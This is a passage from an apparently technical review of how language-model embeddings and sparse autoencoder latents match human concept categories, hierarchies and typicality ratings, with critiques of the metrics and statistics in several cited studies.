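that is, if at least a share θ of the cluster's words belong to the category. (Their printed formula divides by the size of the category instead. A cluster would then need to contain 90% of all nouns to count as a noun cluster, which is hard to reconcile with the match rates they report.) This is the purity of a single cluster, turned into a pass or a fail.

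Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, divide the overlap between a cluster and a category by the size of the cluster, and add a second measure, coverage. Alignment is the share of clusters that are θ-aligned with at least one category. Coverage is the share of categories that have at least one θ-aligned cluster. A model could have high alignment and low coverage if nearly all its clusters fell inside a few large categories.

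Like purity, alignment and coverage don't penalize splitting a category across clusters, so putting every word in its own cluster scores 100% on both. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, and Hawasly and colleagues guard against this extreme case by counting only clusters with more than five different words.

Sajjad and colleagues applied the test to seven models and a long list of categories, from WordNet to word endings. Depending on the model, between 43.6% and 72.4% of clusters matched a category. The two multilingual models scored highest, and Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages teaches a model more about linguistic structure. But those models also break words into smaller pieces, and their clusters often consist of words that share a string of letters. Up to 48% of clusters matched on shared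 letter strings, so spelling can account for much of a high total. The totals also did not follow performance. XLNet had the lowest, although it does better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

Many clusters that matched nothing were mixtures, such as place names together with the adjectives derived from them. Sajjad and colleagues report that a combination of three existing categories accounts for most of the unmatched clusters. Allowing combinations makes the clusters easier to describe, but it also makes a match easier to get, because a combined category contains more words.

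### How often a random cluster would pass

Suppose a cluster contains six randomly chosen tokens. To pass a 90% threshold, all six must have the same label, since five out of six is only 83%. If p is the share of all tokens that have the label, the probability of passing is p⁶. This is 1 in 64 for a label that covers half of all tokens, as a broad "noun" tag might, and 1 in 64 million for a label that covers 5% of them.

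Match rates for different taxonomies therefore can't be compared directly. Among 1,000 random clusters of six tokens, about 16 would match the common label and almost certainly none would match the rare one. The 297 part-of-speech matches are far too many for this kind of chance to explain, but the 39 WordNet matches may be more surprising, because a typical WordNet category covers only a small part of a news vocabulary.

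The threshold and the size of the cluster also matter. Lowering the threshold to 80% lets a cluster pass when five of its six tokens match, which raises the probability from 1.6% to 10.9% for the common label. With 20 tokens and a 90% threshold, it falls to about one in 5,000. This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which they often aren't. If a cluster contains ten occurrences each of three words, and each word always has the same tag, there are only three independent draws, and the probability of a match with the common label is 12.5% despite the 30 tokens. The rule requiring more than five different words also helps with this problem.

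Merging labels also raises match rates. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matched clusters rose from 30% to 50%. The share could not have fallen, because any cluster that matches a narrow tag also matches the broad tag containing it. The researchers concluded that BERT had learned coarser grammatical categories. It may have, but merging also makes random clusters more likely to match. If two tags each cover a quarter of the tokens, a random group of six tokens matches one of them about once in 2,000 tries, but matches the merged tag once in 64.

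Random clusters are a weak baseline because real clusters form around some shared property, which may correlate with several kinds of label. In the study by Sajjad and colleagues, over 98% of the clusters that matched a casing pattern consisted of named entities. If a model groups the names of footballers, the cluster also matches "proper noun" and "initial capital", even though the model did not group the names by part of speech or capitalisation.

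### Larger samples

Ward's method needs so much memory that the early studies could use only a small part of their data. Hawasly and colleagues replaced it with k-means, which clustered about 900,000 tokens in 14 gigabytes of memory, while Ward's method had needed 450 gigabytes for 245,000.

To decide whether k-means or Ward's method was better, the researchers fine-tuned the models, training them further to assign grammatical or semantic tags. A model trained this way should have clusters that resemble the tags, so the method that finds more of these clusters is presumably better. On the same 245,000 tokens, 60.2% of k-means clusters aligned with part-of-speech tags at a 95% threshold, compared with 47.8% for Ward's method. Both had 60% coverage. With the full data, k-means reached 68.3% alignment and 75.5% coverage.

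These high percentages help check the method but are little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text. Durrani and colleagues found that at most 23% of the clusters in a layer of BERT matched a part of speech before fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags, and close to 84% did afterwards. When they trained BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences instead, part-of-speech matches in the final layers dropped below 5%. Alignment therefore changes with the model's training task, which is a good reason to think that it measures something real.

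Hawasly and colleagues also tried Llama-2-7B, a larger model that they did not fine-tune. In its 20th layer, 27.5% of clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and 55.6% of the tags had at least one matching cluster. When they repeated the analysis without words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, a filter like the one in the BERT study, those figures fell to 22.2% and 28.9%. The choice of which words to include nearly halved the number of tags that the clusters covered.

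The method scores highest on programming languages. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, sorted tokens from 30,000 pieces of code into 350 clusters, using embeddings from CodeBERT, a model trained on code and text. They took the reference labels from a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical role of each token. At a 90% threshold, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a label, but coverage was only 50%. The matched clusters shared 36 labels, about nine clusters per label. Code has strict, repetitive grammar, and a few kinds of token, such as variable names, are very common, so part of the 94% probably comes from base rates.

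### Labels written by language models

Parser labels give a token's role in the grammar but not its purpose in the program. Sharma and colleagues had no existing taxonomy of purposes, so they used language models to name the clusters. Their first prompts to GPT-4o listed only the tokens, and it labelled "<" an opening bracket in places where the symbol set a limit on a data type. The labels improved once the researchers added lines of code and worked examples to the prompts. This produced 1,724 different labels, which they reduced by hand to 43. A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then labelled the clusters using a fixed list of tags. Only 21 clusters got the tag for an unclear role.

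To check the quality of GPT-4o's labels, Sharma and colleagues had an expert compare them with labels written by students. The expert rated 95.8% of the model's labels acceptable and preferred its semantic tags to the students' in 83.2% of cases. But there was only one expert, who already knew the list of tags. The expert was also asked for a written explanation only after answering "no", so criticism took more effort than approval.

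Labelling after the fact has a more general weakness. A person or model that has seen the words can nearly always find a description that fits most of them, and a fluent description makes the exceptions easy to overlook. Reducing 1,724 labels to 43 then makes the clusters look more orderly, because groups that had different descriptions now share one. Interpreting the 87.1% in the BERT study would require knowing how often the same annotators accept groups assembled at random. To catch labels that merely sound right, one person could also write a label from half of a cluster's words, and another could use it to pick out the remaining half from a list of similar words.

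### What makes a hierarchy

A taxonomy has levels as well as groups. At a minimum, everything in a child category must also be in its parent category. For example, every robin is a bird, but some birds aren't robins.

Agglomerative clustering produces nested groups whatever the data, so the nesting is not evidence of anything. To test whether the larger groups make sense, Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree and asked whether the two would form a meaningful group together. They said yes for 142 of 187 pairs, or 76%. In one example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combine into a cluster of rock bands. The test covers only one step up the tree and uses the same generous definition of "meaningful".

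Sparse autoencoders need a different test, since several latents can be active at once and nothing forces them to form a hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues proposed seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy and a way to measure each without human labels. Their running example is a latent for tennis with a child latent for tennis rackets. The measures below take pictures as inputs and use an image model's embeddings to measure how similar the pictures are.

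| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Each latent stands for something recognisable | average similarity between the images that activate it |
| The child is more specific than the parent | share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of one parent belong together | average similarity between the children's typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | share of the child's images on which the parent is also active |
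| The parent is at least as active as the child | share of images with both active on which this is true |
| An active parent usually has an active child | share of the parent's images on which at least one child is active |
| Parent and child activity rise together | rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

The relation Grandien and colleagues use is looser than the one in a taxonomy. They deliberately include links like the one between a tennis racket and tennis, even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. A set of latents could therefore meet all seven requirements and still look nothing like WordNet.

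### Results for sparse autoencoders on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of sparse autoencoder on embeddings from three image encoders: CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and the part of the Gemma 4 model that processes images. Most of the autoencoders had 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time. For five of the six types, the hierarchy had to be built afterwards. The researchers ran 500,000 images through each autoencoder and linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to images that activated the child strongly. They used another 500,000 images for scoring. (The Gemma runs used fewer images.)

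A standard sparse autoencoder on CLIP already met the structural requirements fairly well. About a third of its latents had a place in the hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But few latents were more than two levels deep, and parents were rarely active alongside any of their children.

Only one type produced many deeper levels. It is trained to rebuild each embedding several times, first with 64 active latents, then with 128 and so on up to all 6,144, which rewards it for putting the most useful information in the first few. On CLIP, its hierarchy contained 3,341 latents, 1,147 of them at the third level or below. Not all of that depth is genuine. For about 1,700 of its latents, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Some of these latents may be near-duplicates, and the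 requirement that siblings be similar rewards them.

Some of the groupings are sensible and others are accidental. A latent for birds has various species as its children, along with angels, presumably because they have wings. A latent for chickens has roosters, hens and eggs. Another groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, because CLIP learned from captions that use the word *pool* for all three. Another was automatically labeled "Asheville" but mostly responds to birds in flight, and its children include pictures of the moon.

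Grandien and colleagues checked the structural measures on ImageNet, a collection of pictures with a known hierarchy of classes. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, as it should. This supports the measure of specificity, but the researchers acknowledge that the measures are no substitute for people looking at the result.

### Absorption

The main obstacle Grandien and colleagues identify is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. This results from how sparse autoencoders are trained.

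Suppose a model represents a robin as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for birds in general and one for robins in particular. An autoencoder could rebuild this vector with a bird latent and a robin latent, each with an activation of 1. If the penalty is λ times the total activation, it would be 2λ. Alternatively, the robin latent could point halfway between the two directions and rebuild the vector alone, with an activation of √2. The rebuilt vector would be identical, but the penalty would be only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a bird latent that responds to every bird except robins. The incentive is similar in autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents, because leaving the bird latent inactive allows another latent to be active.

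A researcher who labels the general latent from its strongest examples will call it a bird latent and may not notice that it doesn't activate for robins. The researcher also can't tell from the missing link whether the underlying model treats robins as birds. In this example the model does so perfectly, but the autoencoder's latents don't show it.

Grandien and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring a parent to be active in 90% of its child's cases, which keeps the most severely absorbed pairs out of the hierarchy. Among the remaining pairs, they found a milder version they call soft absorption, in which both parent and child are active but the parent becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. The average correlation between parents and children was positive for every type of autoencoder, but each type had many families with a negative correlation. A negative correlation is not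 always a fault, since a picture of an egg may be clear evidence of an egg but weaker evidence of a chicken.

One remedy is to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave every general latent its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that latent is active. A child latent can therefore never be active without its parent. They trained the system on a billion vectors from Gemma 2-2B, a language model, and report that it reconstructed them more accurately than a standard sparse autoencoder. In one example, a latent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

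Grandien and colleagues trained the same design on images. It met the requirement for active parents, but the parents were almost always more specific than their children, largely because the children responded to nothing recognisable. The difference between text and images may explain some of the contrast with the earlier results. Whether or not it does, rules about which latents may be active together guarantee the form of a hierarchy but do not determine what its latents represent.

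### Hierarchy as geometry

Muchane and colleagues' design assumes that a model represents a corgi as the sum of a vector for dogs and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. That idea comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), who try to derive the shape of a hierarchy from how a language model chooses words in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

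At its output, a language model has a vector ℓ for the text so far and a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)), so a token is more likely when its vector points in a similar direction to ℓ. Park and colleagues look for a vector v for "animal" that makes animal words more likely when added to ℓ but changes nothing else, including the odds of *dog* against *cat*. Adding v multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by exp(v · g(y)), so those odds stay the same only if v · g(dog) equals v · g(cat). Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with v, and with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. In this idealised case, v cannot represent one animal as more typical than another.

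The same reasoning gives a rule for how the levels of a hierarchy relate. The animal vector must not favour mammals over birds, so it has to be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vectors for categories at one level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid shape called a polytope.

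Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues applied a transformation called whitening, which shifts and stretches the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and they argue that it makes independent concepts perpendicular. They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models from lists of words for each concept, and found the relations they had predicted.

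### Would any categories do?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these geometric relations would appear for almost any categories. The essay repeats the analysis with the original code and five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated things. These categories show the same right angles and polytopes. Animal categories also show them when random numbers replace the model's trained token vectors.

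A toy example explains why. Take six tokens, a to f, in a space with six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Now invent a category, "blegg", for a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", for a alone. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for a category is the average of its members, so

blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a

If each token vector has length 1, then blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3. The two products are equal, so blegg is perpendicular to lant minus blegg, as the theory requires of animal and mammal. (The essay adds the three vectors, which breaks this relation, but its argument works if they are averaged instead.) The result is the same for any group inside any larger group, whatever the tokens mean, because both products equal one divided by the size of the larger group.

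Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but they can come close. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes are even easier to get, since four points in a space that large will almost always form the corners of a tetrahedron.

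The essay also objects that joy and sadness come out perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is less damaging because, in Park and colleagues' account, a word outside a category has a product of zero with the category's vector, so a sadness vector should be unrelated to words for joy. The nonsense categories and the random token vectors are the main problem, because the theory was supposed to describe something the model had learned.

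In slides for a conference talk, Park and colleagues compare the similarities between their concept vectors with the distances between the same concepts in WordNet, and with the similarities between shuffled vectors. The vectors for "mammal" and "animal" are computed from overlapping lists of words, so they will be similar even if the word vectors are random. For example, if 100 animal vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and 25 of them belong to mammals, the cosine between the two averages is √(25/100), or 0.5. Whether the shuffled control answers this objection depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling the finished concept vectors would destroy this similarity and make the unshuffled ones look meaningful by comparison. A fair control would keep the word lists and shuffle the word vectors before computing the concept vectors.

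The theory could still be right about trained models, but right angles and polytopes aren't evidence for it, because invented categories produce them too. Evidence would have to come from a test that distinguishes real categories from invented ones, such as whether adding the mammal vector raises the probability of mammal words that weren't used to compute it.

### Comparison with WikiData

Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, organises knowledge as a network instead of a tree. Statements connect its entries, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can turn such a network into embeddings by training vectors to reproduce its connections, so entries with similar connections get similar vectors. They can then compare the whole arrangement of concepts in a language model with the arrangement in the database, without dividing either into clusters.

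*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* makes this comparison for four families of language models and three kinds of network embedding. It reports that the models organise concepts in ways "strikingly similar" to the databases, and that larger and better models are more similar. This trend is more informative than the similarity itself, because any two spaces built from related information will have something in common, but that alone doesn't explain why the similarity grows as models improve.

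"Human-like" here means similar to WikiData, which records facts that people have agreed to write down. Language models learn from text that contains many of the same facts, so the resemblance is good evidence that they pick up publicly recorded knowledge from that text. It is weaker evidence about how any individual person groups birds, tools or fruit, because WikiData leaves out which birds come to mind first and which cases people find doubtful.

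## Tests against psychologists' categories and typicality ratings

Unlike Wikidata, psychologists' datasets include people's judgments of which items belong to a category and how good an example each one is. Shani and colleagues used these judgments to test more than 40 language models. Clusters of the models' embeddings matched the human categories moderately well, but an item's closeness to the category's name poorly predicted how typical people judged it to be. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, and its claim that models organise concepts more "efficiently" than people follows largely from how the researchers measured efficiency.

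### The benchmark

The human data come from two studies by Rosch (1973, 1975) and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of fuzzy categories. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) give the size of each list in *human-concepts*, the dataset released with their paper.

| List | Items | Categories | Average items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch 1973 | 48 | 8 | 6 |
| Rosch 1975 | 552 | 10 | 55 |
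| McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 | 449 | 18 | 25 |

The items add up to 1,049, as in the paper, but the categories add up to 36, while the paper gives 34. Some items appear more than once, so there are 943 different words, mostly concrete nouns with few senses. Any of McCloskey and Glucksberg's doubtful cases that remain in the benchmark count as full members of their category.

The method needs a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can use it only on models whose weights are public. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters. Closed frontier models may not give the same results.

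### Category boundaries

For each list, Shani and colleagues ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the clusters by AMI. With contextual embeddings from a model's best layer, AMI was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and outscored far larger models. Word2vec also scored about as well as models many times its size, as did GloVe, which learns one fixed vector per word from counts of neighbouring words.

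BERT is an encoder, a type of model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. Most chatbots are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. In the test sentence "This is a robin", a decoder's vector for *robin* has to help predict what follows, so it may represent the bird itself less prominently. To check whether differences in training data could explain the encoders' advantage, Shani and colleagues compared the few model families that they could match on data. Encoders still did better, although the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every other explanation.

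They also followed one decoder, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its AMI rose quickly at first and then slowly, with a lot of noise between stages. Meanwhile, the best layer moved from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. The rise is good evidence that the model learns much of the match from text.

### Conflicting scores for static embeddings

The text of the paper gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but the values in the detailed appendix table cannot average that much, because the highest for any model on any list is 0.29. BERT-large has 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three lists, and many decoders are below 0.05. Two entries, both for small Qwen models, are slightly below zero, so the paper's statement that all models beat random clustering does not hold for every list.

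The same table lists negative NMI values, which are impossible, and many small positive values that are implausible. If 48 words form eight categories of six, shuffling them among eight clusters of six gives an average NMI of 0.30, yet the table has values as low as 0.001 for the 1973 list. The column probably contains a score corrected for chance, since on that list it is within about 0.01 of AMI for nearly every model. An earlier version of the paper has the same figures under the same heading.

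An independent study, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), supports the table over the text. It repeated the test on eight models, including five sizes of Gemma 3. AMI for static embeddings ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. The best contextual layers scored between 0.30 and 0.49, not far below the figures from Shani and colleagues.

The two studies' methods differed. Bolik and colleagues replaced k-means with k-medoids, in which the centre of each cluster must be one of the items. They also divided by the larger of the two entropies in the AMI formula instead of the more usual mean. That choice can lower a positive score, but never by more than half. A score of 0.45 would stay at 0.22 or above, so the choice cannot explain scores near 0.1.

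Static embeddings of present-day models therefore recover the categories only weakly, and much of the match appears once the model has processed the word in a sentence. This is perhaps partly because these models split many words into fragments. The average of the static vectors for "pen" and "guin" may have little to do with birds, and the model's layers have to combine the fragments before they can represent the whole word. Word2vec has a single vector for each whole word, which may be why it does so well despite its age.

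### Typicality from vectors

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between the vectors for each item and the name of its category, for example *robin* and *bird*. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these cosines and people's typicality ratings, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most correlations were below 0.2.

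| Embeddings | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for clusters | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.2 is very weak. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the model puts about 57% of pairs in the same order as people do, compared with 50% by chance. The layers that separate the categories best are no better at matching typicality ratings, and in BERT-large they are clearly worse than the static embeddings. One would expect this pattern from a model that groups all the birds together without placing robins near the middle of the group.

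The paper describes this measure inconsistently, as similarity to the category's name in the text but to the centre of a cluster in the table captions. The captions also define higher human scores as less typical, so agreement with people should produce negative correlations, as the earlier version stated. The later tables keep that definition but contain mostly positive correlations, which taken literally would mean that word2vec ranks penguins as more typical birds than robins.

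More likely, the researchers reversed some of the human scores and forgot to update the captions. In the earlier version, BERT-large had correlations of −0.43 and −0.20 on Rosch's lists but 0.21 on McCloskey and Glucksberg's, as would happen if the original scores ran in opposite directions. In the later version, all three are positive. The revision also fixed the significance marks, which had labelled a correlation of −0.004 significant but not one of −0.43. Shani and colleagues do not state in the dataset's description which way the scores run, so anyone who reuses the data could make the same mistake.

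Another reason to treat the correlations with caution is that they appear to pool all the categories on a list. On the 1973 list, the researchers mark 0.301 as significant but not 0.280. This fits a test on all 48 items, where the threshold is about 0.285. For the six items in a single category, the threshold would be almost 0.9.

Pooling items from different categories can hide agreement between a model and people. Suppose people give three birds the ratings 1, 2 and 3, and three tools the same ratings. A model orders both groups exactly as people do, but the birds' similarities to *bird* are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the tools' similarities to *tool* are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The rank correlation is perfect within each category but only 0.48 over all six items, because the tools are less similar to *tool* than the birds are to *bird*. Typicality is a comparison among members of the same category,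 so researchers should calculate the correlation within each category and then average the results.

Vemuri, Shah and Varma did that for 27 categories in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) and got higher figures. Their human data came from 250 people who named as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds. An item counted as more typical if more people named it. This measure favours common words, which come to mind easily. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the average vector of its category.

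The average correlation ranged from 0.09 for XLNet to 0.43 for MiniLM, a small model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. GloVe reached 0.42 and word2vec 0.22. Vemuri and colleagues got comparable results when they used the category's name in place of the average vector. If that holds for the other models, the confusion in Shani and colleagues' captions matters less than the pooling.

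Models predicted human typicality ratings less well from pictures than from words. The vision models that Vemuri and colleagues tested had average correlations with the ratings between 0.01 and 0.15. Combining MiniLM with AlexNet, an early vision model, raised the correlation to 0.50, but the researchers fitted the combination to the human data separately for each category, and adding a predictor can't make such a fit worse. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, scored 0.41 from its text vectors and 0.27 from its image vectors. Even the 0.50 correlation leaves most of the human ordering unexplained.

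### Are models more efficient than people?

Shani and colleagues interpret the weak typicality results as a sign of compression. They argue that models discard detail to get compact categories, while people keep "inefficient" representations that preserve nuance. To measure this, they score each grouping by adding its complexity to its distortion.

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/N) Σ n_c σ_c²

Here N is the number of items, n_c is the size of cluster c, and σ_c² is the average squared distance between its members and its centre. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's cluster label carries. The second, distortion, is the average error from replacing every item with the centre of its cluster. A low L means an efficient compromise between the two. The researchers set β, the weight on distortion, to 1 in their main comparison. Putting all the items in one cluster gives zero complexity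 but high distortion, while giving each item its own cluster removes the distortion but raises complexity to its maximum, log₂ N.

K-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories for most of the numbers of clusters the researchers tried. Clusters from contextual embeddings scored worse than those from static embeddings but better than the human categories.

This result was close to inevitable. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance, which is the unweighted distortion term multiplied by N. For a given number of clusters, the best k-means grouping has the lowest possible distortion, so the human categories can at best equal it. The researchers also measure the human categories' distortion with the model's own vectors, so those categories get no credit for doing better by a human standard.

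The complexity term can bias the comparison further. When each item belongs to exactly one cluster, I(X; C) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is highest when all clusters are equally large. Psychologists often give their categories similar numbers of items, as Rosch and Mervis did. K-means can produce one large cluster and several small ones, which lowers the complexity term whether or not the clusters make sense.

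The six words and invented counts from the start of the report show the effect. With two groups, people might separate the living things (robin, crow, apple, pear) from the tools (hammer, saw), which gives a distortion of 19.9. K-means can instead group the birds with the tools, because of the stray 3 in the row for *saw*, and leave the fruit separate, which gives a distortion of 16.5. Both groupings have one group of four and one of two, so their complexity is the same, 0.92 bits. L is therefore 20.8 for the human grouping and 17.4 for k-means, so this measure rates the k-means grouping as more efficient, even though it is based on only 18 invented counts.

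Shani and colleagues also find that human categories have higher average entropy than the model's clusters. They again calculate entropy from the model's vectors, so the result mainly confirms that human categories are more spread out in that space. To find out how efficient people are, researchers would need to measure distortion in a space built from people's own similarity judgments. The model's advantage would then probably reverse, because clusters fitted to that space would be more compact there than the model's clusters.

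Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, study the same trade-off as Shani and colleagues but treat human semantic categories as efficient. They report that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle, while some other leading models settle on low-complexity solutions. Given the disagreement between the two papers, any claim that human categories are inefficient should name the space and the purpose for which efficiency is being judged.

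L is more useful for comparing models with one another, but the comparison is meaningful only when their vectors are on a common scale. Distortion is in squared units of the embedding space, so doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the distortion without changing the clusters.

Shani and colleagues also tested whether L correlates with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Across 13 models the correlation was −0.20 (p = 0.51). They conclude that compressing concepts and doing well on benchmarks are separate abilities, but 13 models are too few to establish that, because the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.68 and 0.39. L also seems to depend on the model family. The four Gemma models all had L values between 2.26 and 2.47, although their MMLU scores ranged from 37% to 72%. Two Llama models of about 8 billion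 parameters had L values of 1.35 and 1.32.

### Would sparse autoencoders do better?

The cosine between two vectors reflects everything they encode, including spelling and grammar. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate this information into different latents, so comparing latents might reveal the human categories more clearly. Bolik and colleagues tested this in their August 2026 study by listing the latents that each word activated and measuring the overlap between two lists. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one. If *robin* and *crow* each activate 60 latents and share 20, the overlap is 20/100, or 0.2.

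The overlaps do carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues applied a related measure to 30,000 snippets of ordinary text, many of the resulting groups were coherent, including one about political conferences. But latents usually matched human categories less well than the original vectors did. In 31 of the 35 combinations of model and autoencoder tested, the best layer scored lower with latents. The four exceptions all used Gemma models and autoencoders that allow relatively many latents to be active at once. Using a larger model didn't help much either. With the original vectors, the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) reached an AMI of 0.47, and the largest (27 billion) reached 0.40.

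Typicality correlations were close to zero for both latents and vectors, even though Bolik and colleagues calculated them within categories, so pooling can't fully explain the weak results in the original study. Some categories, notably crime, had much stronger correlations than others, but large values are expected by chance in short lists. The correlation between two random orderings of six items has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the human scores run from typical to atypical in some lists and the opposite way in others, real agreement would appear as a mixture of positive and negative correlations unless the researchers reversed some of the scores.

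To find out why latents did not help, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases, each adding as many as five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun in each phrase. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents typically became inactive, and the share grew with more adjectives, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. In artificial data made by adding up known features, by contrast, the latents for a combination had mostly been the sum of the latents for its parts.

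Absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, could explain some of the loss, but the losses were similar in autoencoders designed to reduce absorption. Many of the missing latents had been active in earlier layers. At the noun itself, about 80% of these had dropped to around the threshold for activity, and few were strongly suppressed. Small changes in a vector can therefore switch latents off and alter the overlap between two words. Some of the autoencoders also keep a fixed number of latents active, so each new latent must displace an old one.

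The loss may not be an error in the model, because a broken umbrella lacks the most useful property of umbrellas, and a good representation of the phrase might reflect that. Colour is a cleaner test than condition, because painting a shovel yellow changes almost nothing else about it. The experiment shows, however, that a list of active latents cannot serve as a stable list of an object's attributes, the kind of list Rosch and Mervis used to explain typicality.

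### Typicality from a model's answers

All of these tests measure typicality by the distance between vectors, but researchers can also measure it from a model's output. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) uses the probabilities that models assign to sentences such as "football is a sport", which should be higher for more typical members if a model has learned typicality. The correlations with human ratings were positive but modest. Vemuri and colleagues report that the best were about 0.40, for large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In the vector test by Shani and colleagues, RoBERTa-large's correlation was only 0.04 on the ten categories of Rosch's 1975 list. The studies also differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a model can be sensitive to typicality even when its word vectors barely show it.

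*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) similarly reports that the probabilities models produced correlated significantly with Rosch's 1975 ratings in nearly every category. But while models trained to fill in missing words became less certain as items became less typical, as people do, those trained to predict the next word became more certain. A correlation with the ratings therefore doesn't mean that a model handles typical and atypical items as people do.

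The most direct method is to ask a chatbot to rate items on a scale, as psychologists ask people. ChatGPT's typicality ratings resemble people's, and are about as consistent between sessions as those of people who repeat the task a day later. GPT-4 can also judge how typical a book is of its genre at least as well as earlier systems trained for the task. These findings suggest that chatbots' ratings match people's better than measures based on vectors do. The evidence is inconclusive because the studies used different models, items and human measures. The chatbots are also closed, so nobody outside the companies can compare their answers with their internal vectors.

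If the difference holds up, one explanation is that cosine similarity is too crude a measure of typicality. The sentence "This is a robin" doesn't single out being a bird from a robin's other attributes, such as its colour, its size and its association with Christmas. A prompt that asks how typical a robin is as a bird names both the item and the category, so the model can select the relevant information and combine it over many layers. If this explanation is right, low vector correlations show only that typicality isn't encoded as distance from the category name, and the model may still have the information.

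The other explanation is that the answers come from text about typicality. Many psychology textbooks describe Rosch's results, often with the robin and the penguin as examples, and a chatbot could repeat them without grouping birds as people do. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* gives some reason for concern, because it found that larger models followed human typicality more closely when completing statements of category membership, but not when extending a new fact about one item to its whole category.

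Researchers could separate the explanations by applying both methods to the same open models and items. They would also need new human ratings for categories that psychologists have not written about. If the models' prompted ratings still agreed with people's, recall of published results would be an unlikely explanation, and researchers would next need to find which parts of the network produce the models' ratings.

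## Tests against human similarity judgments

Category lists leave out much of what people know about similarity. They put robins, crows and penguins in one group without recording that a robin is more like a crow than like a penguin. Typicality ratings add some detail, but only about how each item relates to its category. Some researchers therefore ask people to compare items directly, and check whether the distances between a model's embeddings follow the same pattern. This method avoids having to choose a number of clusters or decide whether a tomato is a fruit. But broad categories still influence the results, and can account for most of the agreement between the model and people.

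### Collecting the judgments

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar two items are, say from 1 to 7. But some people use high numbers more freely than others, and a rating depends on which other pairs the person sees. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* explains that most pairs in a varied set come from different categories. Someone who has been comparing apples with backpacks is therefore likely to rate any two apples near the top of the scale, which hides differences among apples.

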